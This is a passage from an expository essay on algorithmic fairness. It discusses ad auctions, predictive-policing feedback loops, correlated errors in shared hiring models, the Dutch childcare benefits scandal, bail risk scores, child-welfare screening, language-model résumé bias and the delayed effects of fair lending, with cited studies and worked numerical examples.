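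The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they could not observe the auctions. The careers site paid almost exactly the same per click for men and women. That fits their explanation only if the site lost more auctions for women, which would happen if its maximum bid was the same for everyone. Google, Instagram and Twitter also showed similar advertisements to men more often than to women. The gap was largest on Instagram, with 9,595 showings to men and 1,560 to women, but men also clicked more there, so price may not have been the only cause.

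If price is the explanation, the auction turned a difference in shopping habits into a disparity in access to career information. Inspecting the code would have revealed only an attempt to keep advertisers' costs down. Facebook rejected the simplest fix, a separate campaign for women, because an anti-discrimination rule bars job advertisements from targeting one sex.

The price of advertising to women cannot explain every complaint about job advertising. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto) reports a Dutch decision of February 2025 that Facebook had reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing women advertisements for "typically female professions." If women simply cost more to reach, they would see fewer advertisements for every kind of job. Sorting jobs by sex suggests that the system also learns from who clicked on what, and so repeats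 an existing pattern. In October 2025 the French rights watchdog also found that Facebook's system indirectly discriminated by sex. The company disputes this, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where officers should patrol. The officers then find crimes where they patrol, and their reports are added to those records. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined what this could do in Oakland, California. They compared the police department's records of drug crime with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

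Lum and Isaac then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Here the algorithm passed on a disparity already in the records. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would record 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Its predictions then concentrated increasingly on the places it had already picked.

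For example, suppose each police patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11 percent chance in district B. The department has 1,000 patrols per period. It splits them evenly at first, then in proportion to the crimes recorded in each district in the previous period.

| Period | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
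| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

In period 2, the split of patrols matches the difference in crime exactly. But the records from period 2 reflect both the extra crime in B and the extra patrols there, so the department counts the same difference twice, then three times, and so on. If the two districts had equal crime, the split would not drift, but a mistake in the early records would persist. A department that began with 60 percent of its records from A would keep sending 60 percent of its patrols to A and finding 60 percent of its crime there.

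Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They represented crime records as balls in an urn, with a different colour for each district. The colour of the ball drawn decides which district an officer visits, and finding a crime there adds another ball of that colour. If two districts have crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the share of patrols going to the second eventually approaches 100 percent.

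If the department never discards old records, B can take a very long time to get 90 percent of the patrols. B's records grow by 1.1 percent for every 1 percent growth in A's, so if both districts start with equal records, A's would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times their original number before B reached that share. In the table, B reaches it in 25 periods because the department uses only recent records. The danger is therefore greatest when districts differ a lot or the software uses only recent records.

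Using residents' reports of crime also reduces the problem, because they don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues applied their model to two Oakland districts, the first of which should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, it sent all patrols there. Putting the same figures into their formula with equal weight on residents' reports gives about 60 percent, which is still too high, but much closer. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, but Lum and Isaac point out that reporting depends on how much people trust the police.

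Ensign and colleagues also found a fix. If 90 percent of patrols go to one district, the department randomly drops from its data 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other district. If crime rates are equal, 90 patrols might find nine crimes in the first district and 10 patrols might find one in the second. The expected number left in the data is then 0.9 for each district. In simulations, this kept PredPol's predictions close to the true rates. The fix doesn't help if officers record an offence in one district that they would ignore in the other.

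It is less clear whether any city has suffered a runaway loop. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland work did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police department. PredPol's founders later reported that in Los Angeles, arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether software or human analysts chose the locations. The software could still have passed on an existing disparity, but this result does not suggest that it enlarged one.

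Lum and Isaac also worry that software can give police patrols "unwarranted legitimacy". People can reasonably ask a police chief why officers go to a poor neighbourhood every night. If software chose the neighbourhood, the chief can defend the same patrols by pointing to a system that its makers describe as race-neutral. Lum and Isaac argue for this effect but do not measure it. Narayanan describes something similar in hiring, where vendors advertise that their software has passed a bias audit. He knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether the software predicts job performance. Passing a bias audit may therefore reassure an employer about a tool that treats men and women equally because it fails to predict performance for either.

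### One model and many refusals

A shared hiring algorithm can affect a person's chances across a whole industry. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one private employer does not usually wrong the applicant, who can try elsewhere. The moral problem arises when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data. A quirk that would have kept someone out of one job may then exclude her, without good reason, from most of the jobs she could do.

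If 10,000 qualified people each apply to five firms, and every firm wrongly rejects 20 percent of them, the number rejected by all five depends on whether the firms make the same mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, a person's chance of five rejections is $0.2^5$, or 0.032 percent, so about three people are rejected everywhere. If all five firms use the same model and the same cut-off, 2,000 people are. Each firm rejects 2,000 qualified people in both cases, so an audit of any one firm would show the same error rate. The fairness criteria described earlier would not detect the difference, because each applies to a single set of predictions.

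Researchers can measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. In the example, that is 20 percent divided by 0.032 percent, or 625. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues used this approach in *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022) and found that training models on the same data reliably made their failures overlap more. The effect of building them on the same large pre-trained model was less consistent.

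Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning*, examined commercial systems for classifying text, images and speech. Some inputs were misclassified by every available system, and improving individual systems seldom helped with those inputs. In a comparison of models with dermatologists, both were less accurate for some skin tones, but only the models had a racial disparity in their shared failures.

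Language models, which some employers use to read applications, also often make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so an employer may repeat a rival's mistakes even if it uses a different vendor.

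These studies measure mistakes on test data and do not track whether people found work. Human managers also share prejudices, so assuming that their decisions are completely independent makes hiring without algorithms look better than it is. Still, the studies make it plausible that shared models can create a pattern of exclusion that no employer chose. An applicant who is refused everywhere may take the refusals as proof that she is unqualified.

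### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Narayanan cites this as an example of harm from automated systems that accuse people of welfare fraud without proper safeguards. The authority used a risk model, but much of the damage came from the law and from what officials did.

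Under a Dutch system dating from 2005, the tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. The authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000. A mother who could not prove she had paid €500 of her €2,000 share would have to repay the entire €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

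In 2013, news that a Bulgarian gang had organised large-scale benefit fraud led Dutch politicians to demand tougher enforcement. The tax authority was also introducing a risk model that scored applications and selected the riskiest for an official to check. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. The official checking the application was not told why the score was high. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

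Officials then decided what a check would involve. They stopped payments before establishing any fraud, asked for documents without explaining what was missing, and refused payment plans to parents they classed as grossly negligent or worse. Special teams also investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families who had used one such agency. Those families were suspected because of the agency, so removing nationality from the risk model would not have protected them.

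The contributions multiplied one another. In a hypothetical example, the model gives foreign parents a 4 percent chance of being checked and Dutch parents a 2 percent chance, and officials find a €500 gap in the paperwork in half of all checks.

| | Expected loss, foreign parent | Expected loss, Dutch parent |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses nationality, parent repays the full €10,000 | €200 | €100 |
| Model ignores nationality, parent repays the full €10,000 | €100 | €100 |
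| Model uses nationality, parent repays only €500 | €10 | €5 |

Foreign parents were twice as likely to face a check. Correcting the model would have removed this inequality, but parents would still have faced ruinous demands. Changing the law would have prevented most of the losses but not the inequality. More helpful officials could have reduced both harms by letting parents correct their paperwork.

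The affair also shows that decisions can be hard to contest even when people have a right to appeal. Parents could object and go to court, and many did. But they often didn't know what they were supposed to have done wrong, the official might not know why the model had selected them, and the courts applied the same all-or-nothing rule. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and blamed ministers, parliament, the courts and the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

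### Do algorithms only mirror society?

A common defence of algorithms is that they only reflect the society that produced their data, so critics should complain about society instead. This is a good description of some cases in which an algorithm passes on a disparity. In 2016, journalists found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in areas covered by Amazon's free same-day delivery. Narayanan suspects that a system designed to minimise costs had picked up the effects of segregation and unequal incomes. If so, its only addition to those inequalities was slower delivery for people who were already worse off.

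The defence that an algorithm only reflects society is weaker when the developer could have chosen which facts about society it reflects. The hospital's data showed both what patients cost and how ill they were, so the developer could have used either. Similarly, the Oakland police records accurately showed where officers had made arrests, but they were a poor guide to where people used drugs.

The mirror comparison fits neither feedback nor shared models. A mirror would have sent 52.4 percent of patrols to district B and kept them there. A shared model can repeat one mistake across five workplaces, whereas five managers deciding separately would make different mistakes. In the advertising auction, society caused the higher price of women's attention, but the way Facebook sold that attention caused the gap in who learned about science careers. The Dutch model falls somewhere in between, because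 it reflected a political mood of suspicion toward foreigners but also turned that mood into a rule for choosing whom to investigate.

Even an algorithm that reflects society perfectly can do harm once an institution acts on its output, as in the earlier example of a hiring algorithm that accurately predicts whom prejudiced managers will promote. Still, the defence has a practical point, because improving an algorithm that mirrors an injustice may leave the injustice unchanged and make it easier to ignore. Kusner and Loftus make this argument about policing in a 2020 article, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Kusner and Loftus argue that predicting crime more accurately would not change the fact that police officers in many neighbourhoods live elsewhere and may have little stake in the people they arrest.

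## How algorithms reduce injustice, and compared with what

The hospital score that understated Black patients' illness was easier to correct than a prejudiced doctor would have been, because researchers could find the fault in the data, choose a new target variable and remove most of the bias. Supporters of algorithms think that institutions can often do this, and that correcting a formula is much easier than correcting the judgement of staff.

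### Why an algorithm might discriminate less than a person

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Cass Sunstein and two colleagues, makes the strongest version of this case. People who discriminate seldom say so, and they may not know they are doing it. If a manager rejects a woman because another candidate seemed more driven, a court can't rerun the interview with a man in her place. But an investigator with access to a hiring algorithm can change one entry in a file and see whether the score changes. She can also find out which target variable the developers chose and check whether another would have been better for women. Changing one entry shows only how the model responds to that entry, for the reasons Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give, but an investigator can't learn even that much from a manager's recollection of a decision.

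All of this depends on access to the models and their training data. Kleinberg and his co-authors want the law to require institutions to keep both so that outsiders can examine them. Outsiders often lack this access. *Psychological AI*, a paper on designing algorithms around human psychology, points out that the formula behind COMPAS is secret, so researchers don't even know whether it is linear.

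Human judges have a poor enough record that algorithms are worth comparing with them. In the data behind *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, judges were 3.6 percentage points more likely to set money bail for Black defendants than for white ones, and when they did, the amount was $9,923 higher. These gaps alone do not prove bias, because the defendants may have differed in risk, so the researchers looked at borderline cases. If judges hold everyone to one standard, the riskiest white defendants they release should get into trouble as often as the riskiest Black defendants. In Miami and Philadelphia, the white defendants got into trouble more often, which means judges had accepted risks from them that they would not accept from Black defendants.

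It is less obvious that algorithms predict better than people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* starts from an experiment by Dressel and Farid, who gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. But the participants were told after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get such feedback. In the later study, algorithms did better than people when participants received no feedback or when they were given more facts about each defendant.

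### The New York bail simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated how much an algorithm could improve bail decisions. Using records of about 750,000 people who came before bail judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013, they trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court, then calculated what would have happened if the model had decided whom to jail.

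Comparing an algorithm with judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails a young man because he seems agitated in court, a detail his file does not mention. Released people with identical files may have been calmer and safer. If the researchers assume he would have behaved like the people who were released, an algorithm that releases him will look better than it is.

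Differences between judges partly solve this problem. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Suppose the lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and the strict ones release 80. The researchers can start with the 90, whose behaviour is on record, and remove the ten the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judges released. If fewer people in the algorithm's group missed court, its choices were better than the strict judges', and in New York they were.

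This comparison covers only the step from lenient to strict. To simulate a policy for every defendant, the researchers assumed that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar files, and checked how sensitive the results were to that assumption. In this simulation, using the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" in the main results means failure to appear, the risk that New York law directed judges to consider, though violent crime and other categories fell too.

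When the model ranked everyone by risk alone, about 90 percent of the people it would have jailed were Black or Hispanic, compared with 89 percent of those the judges jailed. When the researchers made it jail each racial group at the same rate, the share fell to 82 percent and crime still fell by about 23 percent. This constraint reduced the gain by less than two percentage points. The impossibility theorems still apply to this model, but the judges' ranking was so far from the best available that the county could have had both less crime and a smaller racial gap.

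### Risk scores in the hands of judges

In practice, courts give judges a score and let them decide. Kentucky has used such a score since 1976. According to an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the version used from 2011 to 2013 was a list of yes-or-no questions worth different numbers of points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider the risk score and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The Intercept (2020) reports Megan Stevenson's finding that such releases rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges were returning to their old habits.

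Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia, which uses risk scores in sentencing, and found little or no effect on incarceration in either state. Judges also differed widely in how they used the scores. *Judging Risk* found the same variation in Virginia's sentencing data, and a survey of judges found them divided over whether risk assessment belonged in sentencing.

Stevenson and Doleac's longer study of Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, helps explain why. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that the tool rated young people as risky because they reoffend more, while judges kept treating youth as grounds for mercy, which is a mistake only if predicted crime is all that matters in sentencing.

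A recommendation can also change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses the fact that Kentucky's tool came with lenient advice only in some cases. Defendants with 13 and 14 points present almost the same risk, but only those with 13 fell in a band with a lenient default. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright thinks judges faced less blame for mistakes when they had this advice, because if a released defendant committed a serious crime, they could answer that the state's own tool had recommended release. If so, a written rule favouring release might have achieved some of the same effect without a prediction.

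Defendants did not all benefit equally from this protection. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an earlier paper by the same economist, found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Differences between counties may therefore not fully explain the racial gap that opened in Kentucky.

An algorithm that reduces jailing in a simulation can increase it in practice if judges fear blame. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, judges would jail 300. As in the New York simulation, an algorithm could cut that number by 41.9 percent, to 174, with no more crime. If the judges would have jailed 100 of those 174 anyway and released the other 74, the tool advises them to release 200 people they would have jailed and to jail 74 they would have released. If fear of blame leads them to take all of the advice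 to jail but only a third of the advice to release, they end up jailing about 307 people, even though the model is as accurate as it was in the simulation.

### Are the judges' overrides any good?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether judges should simply follow the algorithm, in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk score. The paper compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, it estimates how many would have missed court or been arrested if the 80 percent with the lowest scores had been released instead. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who disagreed with the algorithm only about how many people to release would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

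On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly seven in ten could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The remaining tenth of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage seems to have come from what they learned outside the file. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

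A county that wanted to give discretion only to its best judges would have trouble identifying them by reputation. The best judges had similar politics, demographics and experience to the others, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The county would need a record of each judge's overrides. A risk score makes that record possible because it gives the county something to compare the judge with, which is a modest version of the claim that algorithms expose discrimination.

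These results are stronger evidence for automation than the Virginia ones, because bail judges in that city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. But recorded misconduct includes arrests, so some of the judges' apparent errors may reflect police behaviour. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

### Screening reports of child abuse

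The best evidence that a score can help comes from child protection. American agencies receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and staff have minutes to decide which families to investigate. But Oregon dropped a tool for these decisions in 2022 after concerns about racial bias.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For a random half of 4,681 children, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The model used neither race nor the new allegation. It summarised family history that the workers could already look up.

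Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the agency's own decisions could not easily distort. Children whose teams could see a score had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries and did better on an index of six signs of maltreatment. The evidence for both results is moderate. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty for the index and about one time in fifteen for injuries. The researchers had also chosen the six measures in advance, though not the index. But all six moved in the right direction, and results for children whose scores were temporarily unavailable were similar to the control group's.

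The results for disadvantaged groups are weaker. Estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50 to 80 percent, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but it came from a software command that mishandled the variables. The abstract still says that harm fell "especially among disadvantaged groups," which is more than the corrected tests support.

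Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but with it, the rates were similar. This could be a large reduction in unwarranted intrusion, but the sample contained only 170 Black children, and as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

The teams chose better which families to investigate, even though they did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often than before. In their meeting notes, teams that could see the score wrote more about custody, siblings, and what had changed since earlier reports. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. It seems that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history and left more time for the new allegation, which nobody could have predicted by auditing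 the model.

The law did not allow the trial to include an arm in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what the results would have been. They assumed that the agency would have investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. If workers had investigated a child below that cutoff, Grimon and Mills assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. Even so, workers who could see the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and they investigated Hispanic and low-income children less disproportionately.

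Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a similar tool, is consistent with this. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton et al., 2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between Black and white children's investigation rates, and that workers reduced it to 9 percent. Critics can cite this as evidence that the algorithm is biased, but two before-and-after studies cited by Grimon and Mills found that racial disparities fell when agencies adopted such tools. Both can be true, because workers who use the tool may be fairer than the algorithm alone and fairer than they were without it.

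None of these studies examines whether agencies should investigate so many families. About 37 percent of American children go through an investigation before adulthood, and some families find it traumatic. The Colorado trial held the investigation rate at about 30 percent of reports, so it did not test whether a lower rate with more voluntary help would have been better still.

### Language models and job applicants

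Employers now use language models to read applications and conduct interviews, and the evidence on bias is mixed. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, had models rank résumés that differed only in the name. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests and names associated with women in 11 percent.

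*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings* (2025) tested chat models from several leading companies on hiring decisions. When the instructions were short, telling the models not to discriminate was enough to remove the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent. The researchers then found and neutralised the parts of the models' internal activity that represented race and sex, which reduced the differences to below 2.5 percent. No manager can undergo that procedure, so this is good evidence that models can be corrected in ways that people can't. It is also evidence that a biased model can pass an audit conducted under artificial conditions.

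Human recruiters are biased too. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large companies, which were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. A screening model with no racial preference would improve on that, but one that favours Black applicants would give other applicants reason to complain instead.

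A human reviewer who is fair when working alone may still pass on a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates with and without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates, but when the AI favoured one race, they followed its advice up to 90 percent of the time.

Language models can also help without making the decision. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers and were 17 percent more likely to still be in the job a month after starting. They were also about half as likely to report sex discrimination, though such reports do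 not measure discrimination directly. When the company let applicants choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI. These results are evidence against the view that automated interviews are always demeaning.

Narayanan objects mainly to games and one-way videos that have no proven connection to the job. He concedes that traditional interviews are not very effective either, so an employer who replaces them may lose little accuracy. He concludes that employers use the software to avoid admitting that hiring doesn't work.

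### Better predictions or more places

Perdomo argues in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) that an agency should sometimes use a cruder model and help more families. Whether it should depends on how good its predictions already are, how many people it can serve and what each improvement costs.

Suppose an office offers family support at $1,000 a place and has an extra $200,000. At present, 40 percent of the families it selects are in serious need. It could spend the money on a better model, which would raise this to 44 percent, or on 200 more places, which would go to families lower on the current list, of whom 30 percent are in serious need.

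| Families in serious need who get a place | Office with 1,000 places | Office with 5,000 places |
|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 400 | 2,000 |
| Better model | 440 | 2,200 |
| 200 more places | 460 | 2,060 |

The small office should buy places and the large one should buy the model, because a model costs the same however many families it ranks. In the small office, the model would have to reach 46 percent to break even. The extra places also go to 140 families who are not in serious need but may still benefit. No family loses a place this way, whereas with a better model some families lose places to others.

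Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied the same choice in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, using data on long-term unemployment in Germany. They found that improving predictions is relatively most valuable when the existing ones are almost useless or close to perfect. Many public agencies have predictions between these extremes, where more caseworkers may do more good.

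Sometimes an agency does not need predictions about individuals. Where structural injustice determines who fails, choosing which places to help may work as well. Wisconsin scores public school students for their risk of dropping out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores were accurate but could not rule out that they had no effect on graduation. It also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts instead of students, because the risk was concentrated in particular places.

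### Choosing the comparison case

To say that an algorithm reduces injustice, we therefore need to compare it with something, and a county usually has several alternatives. The following invented figures show how many people a county would jail before trial who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble if released.

| What the county does | Jailed needlessly, group A | Jailed needlessly, group B | Missed court dates |
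|---|---|---|---|
| Judges decide alone | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Judges see an algorithm's score | 150 | 90 | 300 |
| Judges see a simple points score | 150 | 90 | 300 |
| Release for most charges, with reminders and bus fares | 80 | 50 | 310 |
| No detention based on predictions | 0 | 0 | 400 |

Compared with past practice, the algorithm spares 60 people a needless stay in jail and reduces the gap between the groups from 100 to 60. The points score would have given the county the same benefits for less money. Compared with wider release, the algorithm jails 110 more people needlessly to prevent ten missed court dates.

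The row for the simple score is realistic. *Psychological AI* describes a method that selects a few features, fits an ordinary regression and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. This sacrifices precision but can make predictions more reliable. A rule that uses only age and earlier missed court dates predicts failure to appear about as well as machine learning with dozens of features. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* calls for complex models to be open to inspection, and a simple score partly meets that demand because a defence lawyer can check it by hand.

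The last two rows resemble Green's reforms, which reduce how much depends on the prediction instead of making the prediction better. A vendor will compare the tool with the judges, and an opponent of pretrial detention will compare it with release. Which comparison matters depends on who is choosing. A judge deciding under current law can choose only whether to look at a score, so the relevant alternatives are past practice and the simple rule. A legislature can change the law and fund the buses, so if it considers only the first two rows, it leaves out the options that only it can provide.

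An improvement over past practice can also leave serious injustice in place. The 150 harmless people in group A who still go to jail may have a non-comparative complaint, even though the number used to be 200. People who accept Narayanan's objection to detaining anyone because of a prediction can still prefer the algorithm to the judges while the county keeps detaining people. Similarly, someone who opposes a tax can still want it calculated correctly.

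## What happens to a fairness intervention over time

A county that compares jail policies using last year's defendants assumes that next year's defendants will be similar. That assumption can be wrong, because a policy changes people's circumstances and gives them reasons to behave differently. In predictive policing, for example, police departments use records from earlier patrols to decide where to send later ones. Fairness corrections can also change circumstances and behavior, and some may hurt the people they are supposed to protect.

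### Loans that lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that lends to two groups and calculated how one round of loans would change each group's average credit score. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. These figures are assumptions, not measurements. If a borrower repays with probability $p$, a loan changes her score on average by

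$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds.

If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it lends only when $p$, the chance of repayment, is above 80 percent. Applicants with a chance between 67 and 80 percent would benefit on average from loans that the bank doesn't want to make, so a fairness rule that gets them those loans helps their group. But if the rule also makes the bank lend to people below 67 percent, those loans do more harm than good.

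In an invented group of 100 loan applicants, 20 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 30 have a 75 percent chance and 50 have a 50 percent chance. One unit of profit is what the bank earns on one repaid loan.

| Who gets a loan | Approval rate | Change in the group's average score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 best risks | 20% | +10.5 | +10 |
| Also the 30 middling risks | 50% | +16.1 | +2.5 |
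| Also 30 of the worst risks | 80% | +4.9 | −42.5 |
| Everyone | 100% | −2.6 | −72.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank would approve 20 percent of this group. If demographic parity with another group required it to approve 80 percent, this group's average score would still rise a little, but less than it would have without the rule. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. If the bank approved more than 93 percent, the average score would fall, which they call active harm. A bank may go that far if the disadvantaged group is small, because making extra bad loans to a few people costs it less than refusing good loans to many.

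Liu and colleagues then used 301,536 real credit scores from 2003 to compare Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what it gained from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay, changed the average about as much as profit-seeking did, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times the gain, a loan was profitable on average only if the borrower had at least a 91 percent chance of repaying, and even demographic parity did not lead the bank to lend enough to lower the average. So whether demographic parity harmed Black borrowers depended on how much a default cost the bank relative to its gain from a repaid loan.

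Liu and colleagues proved that a profit-seeking bank never lowers a group's average score, but this does not show that banks should be left to pursue profit. They assumed that the bank's loss from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, is larger than the borrower's. A lender that makes money from late fees might not fit this assumption. They also assumed that refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. If the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, fairness rules help in a wider range of cases, because they make up for loans that it wrongly withholds.

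If a bank can predict the effects of its loans, it can aim for good effects directly. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the table, the bank could achieve the best result for the group by giving up 7.5 units of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user chooses. But as *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, methods of this kind need records of what happened to people after earlier decisions, because they estimate delayed effects from those records.

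### Parity without looking at sex

Unlike the borrowers in the lending model, real applicants often try to improve their chances of a loan, and some fairness methods reward them for pointless changes. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that aim to equalise selection rates with a model that is formally blind to sex. These methods use applicants' sex to train the model but hide it when the model scores new applicants.

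A simulated firm had always hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so the firm had hired far more men. One fairness intervention made the hiring rates nearly equal by favouring long hair, which was more common among women. Some short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, and some long-haired men with less experience got jobs.

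Hair length is a deliberately silly feature, but the method had a similar effect on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, the same data as in the earlier example where equalising admissions favoured subfields popular with women. The programme had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers added discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The correction then turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose files looked more like those of male applicants. The experiment shows how such a method can harm women, but not how often it would where the discrimination is real.

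Lipton and colleagues proved that the most accurate way to reach a given ratio of selection rates is to set a separate cut-off for each sex. This also preserves the ranking within each sex, so no woman loses a place to a woman with a lower score. In the admissions data, the blind method could not raise women's admission rate above 77.6 percent of men's. Separate cut-offs could make the rates about equal while reducing accuracy by less than 1 percent, but the law may forbid them.

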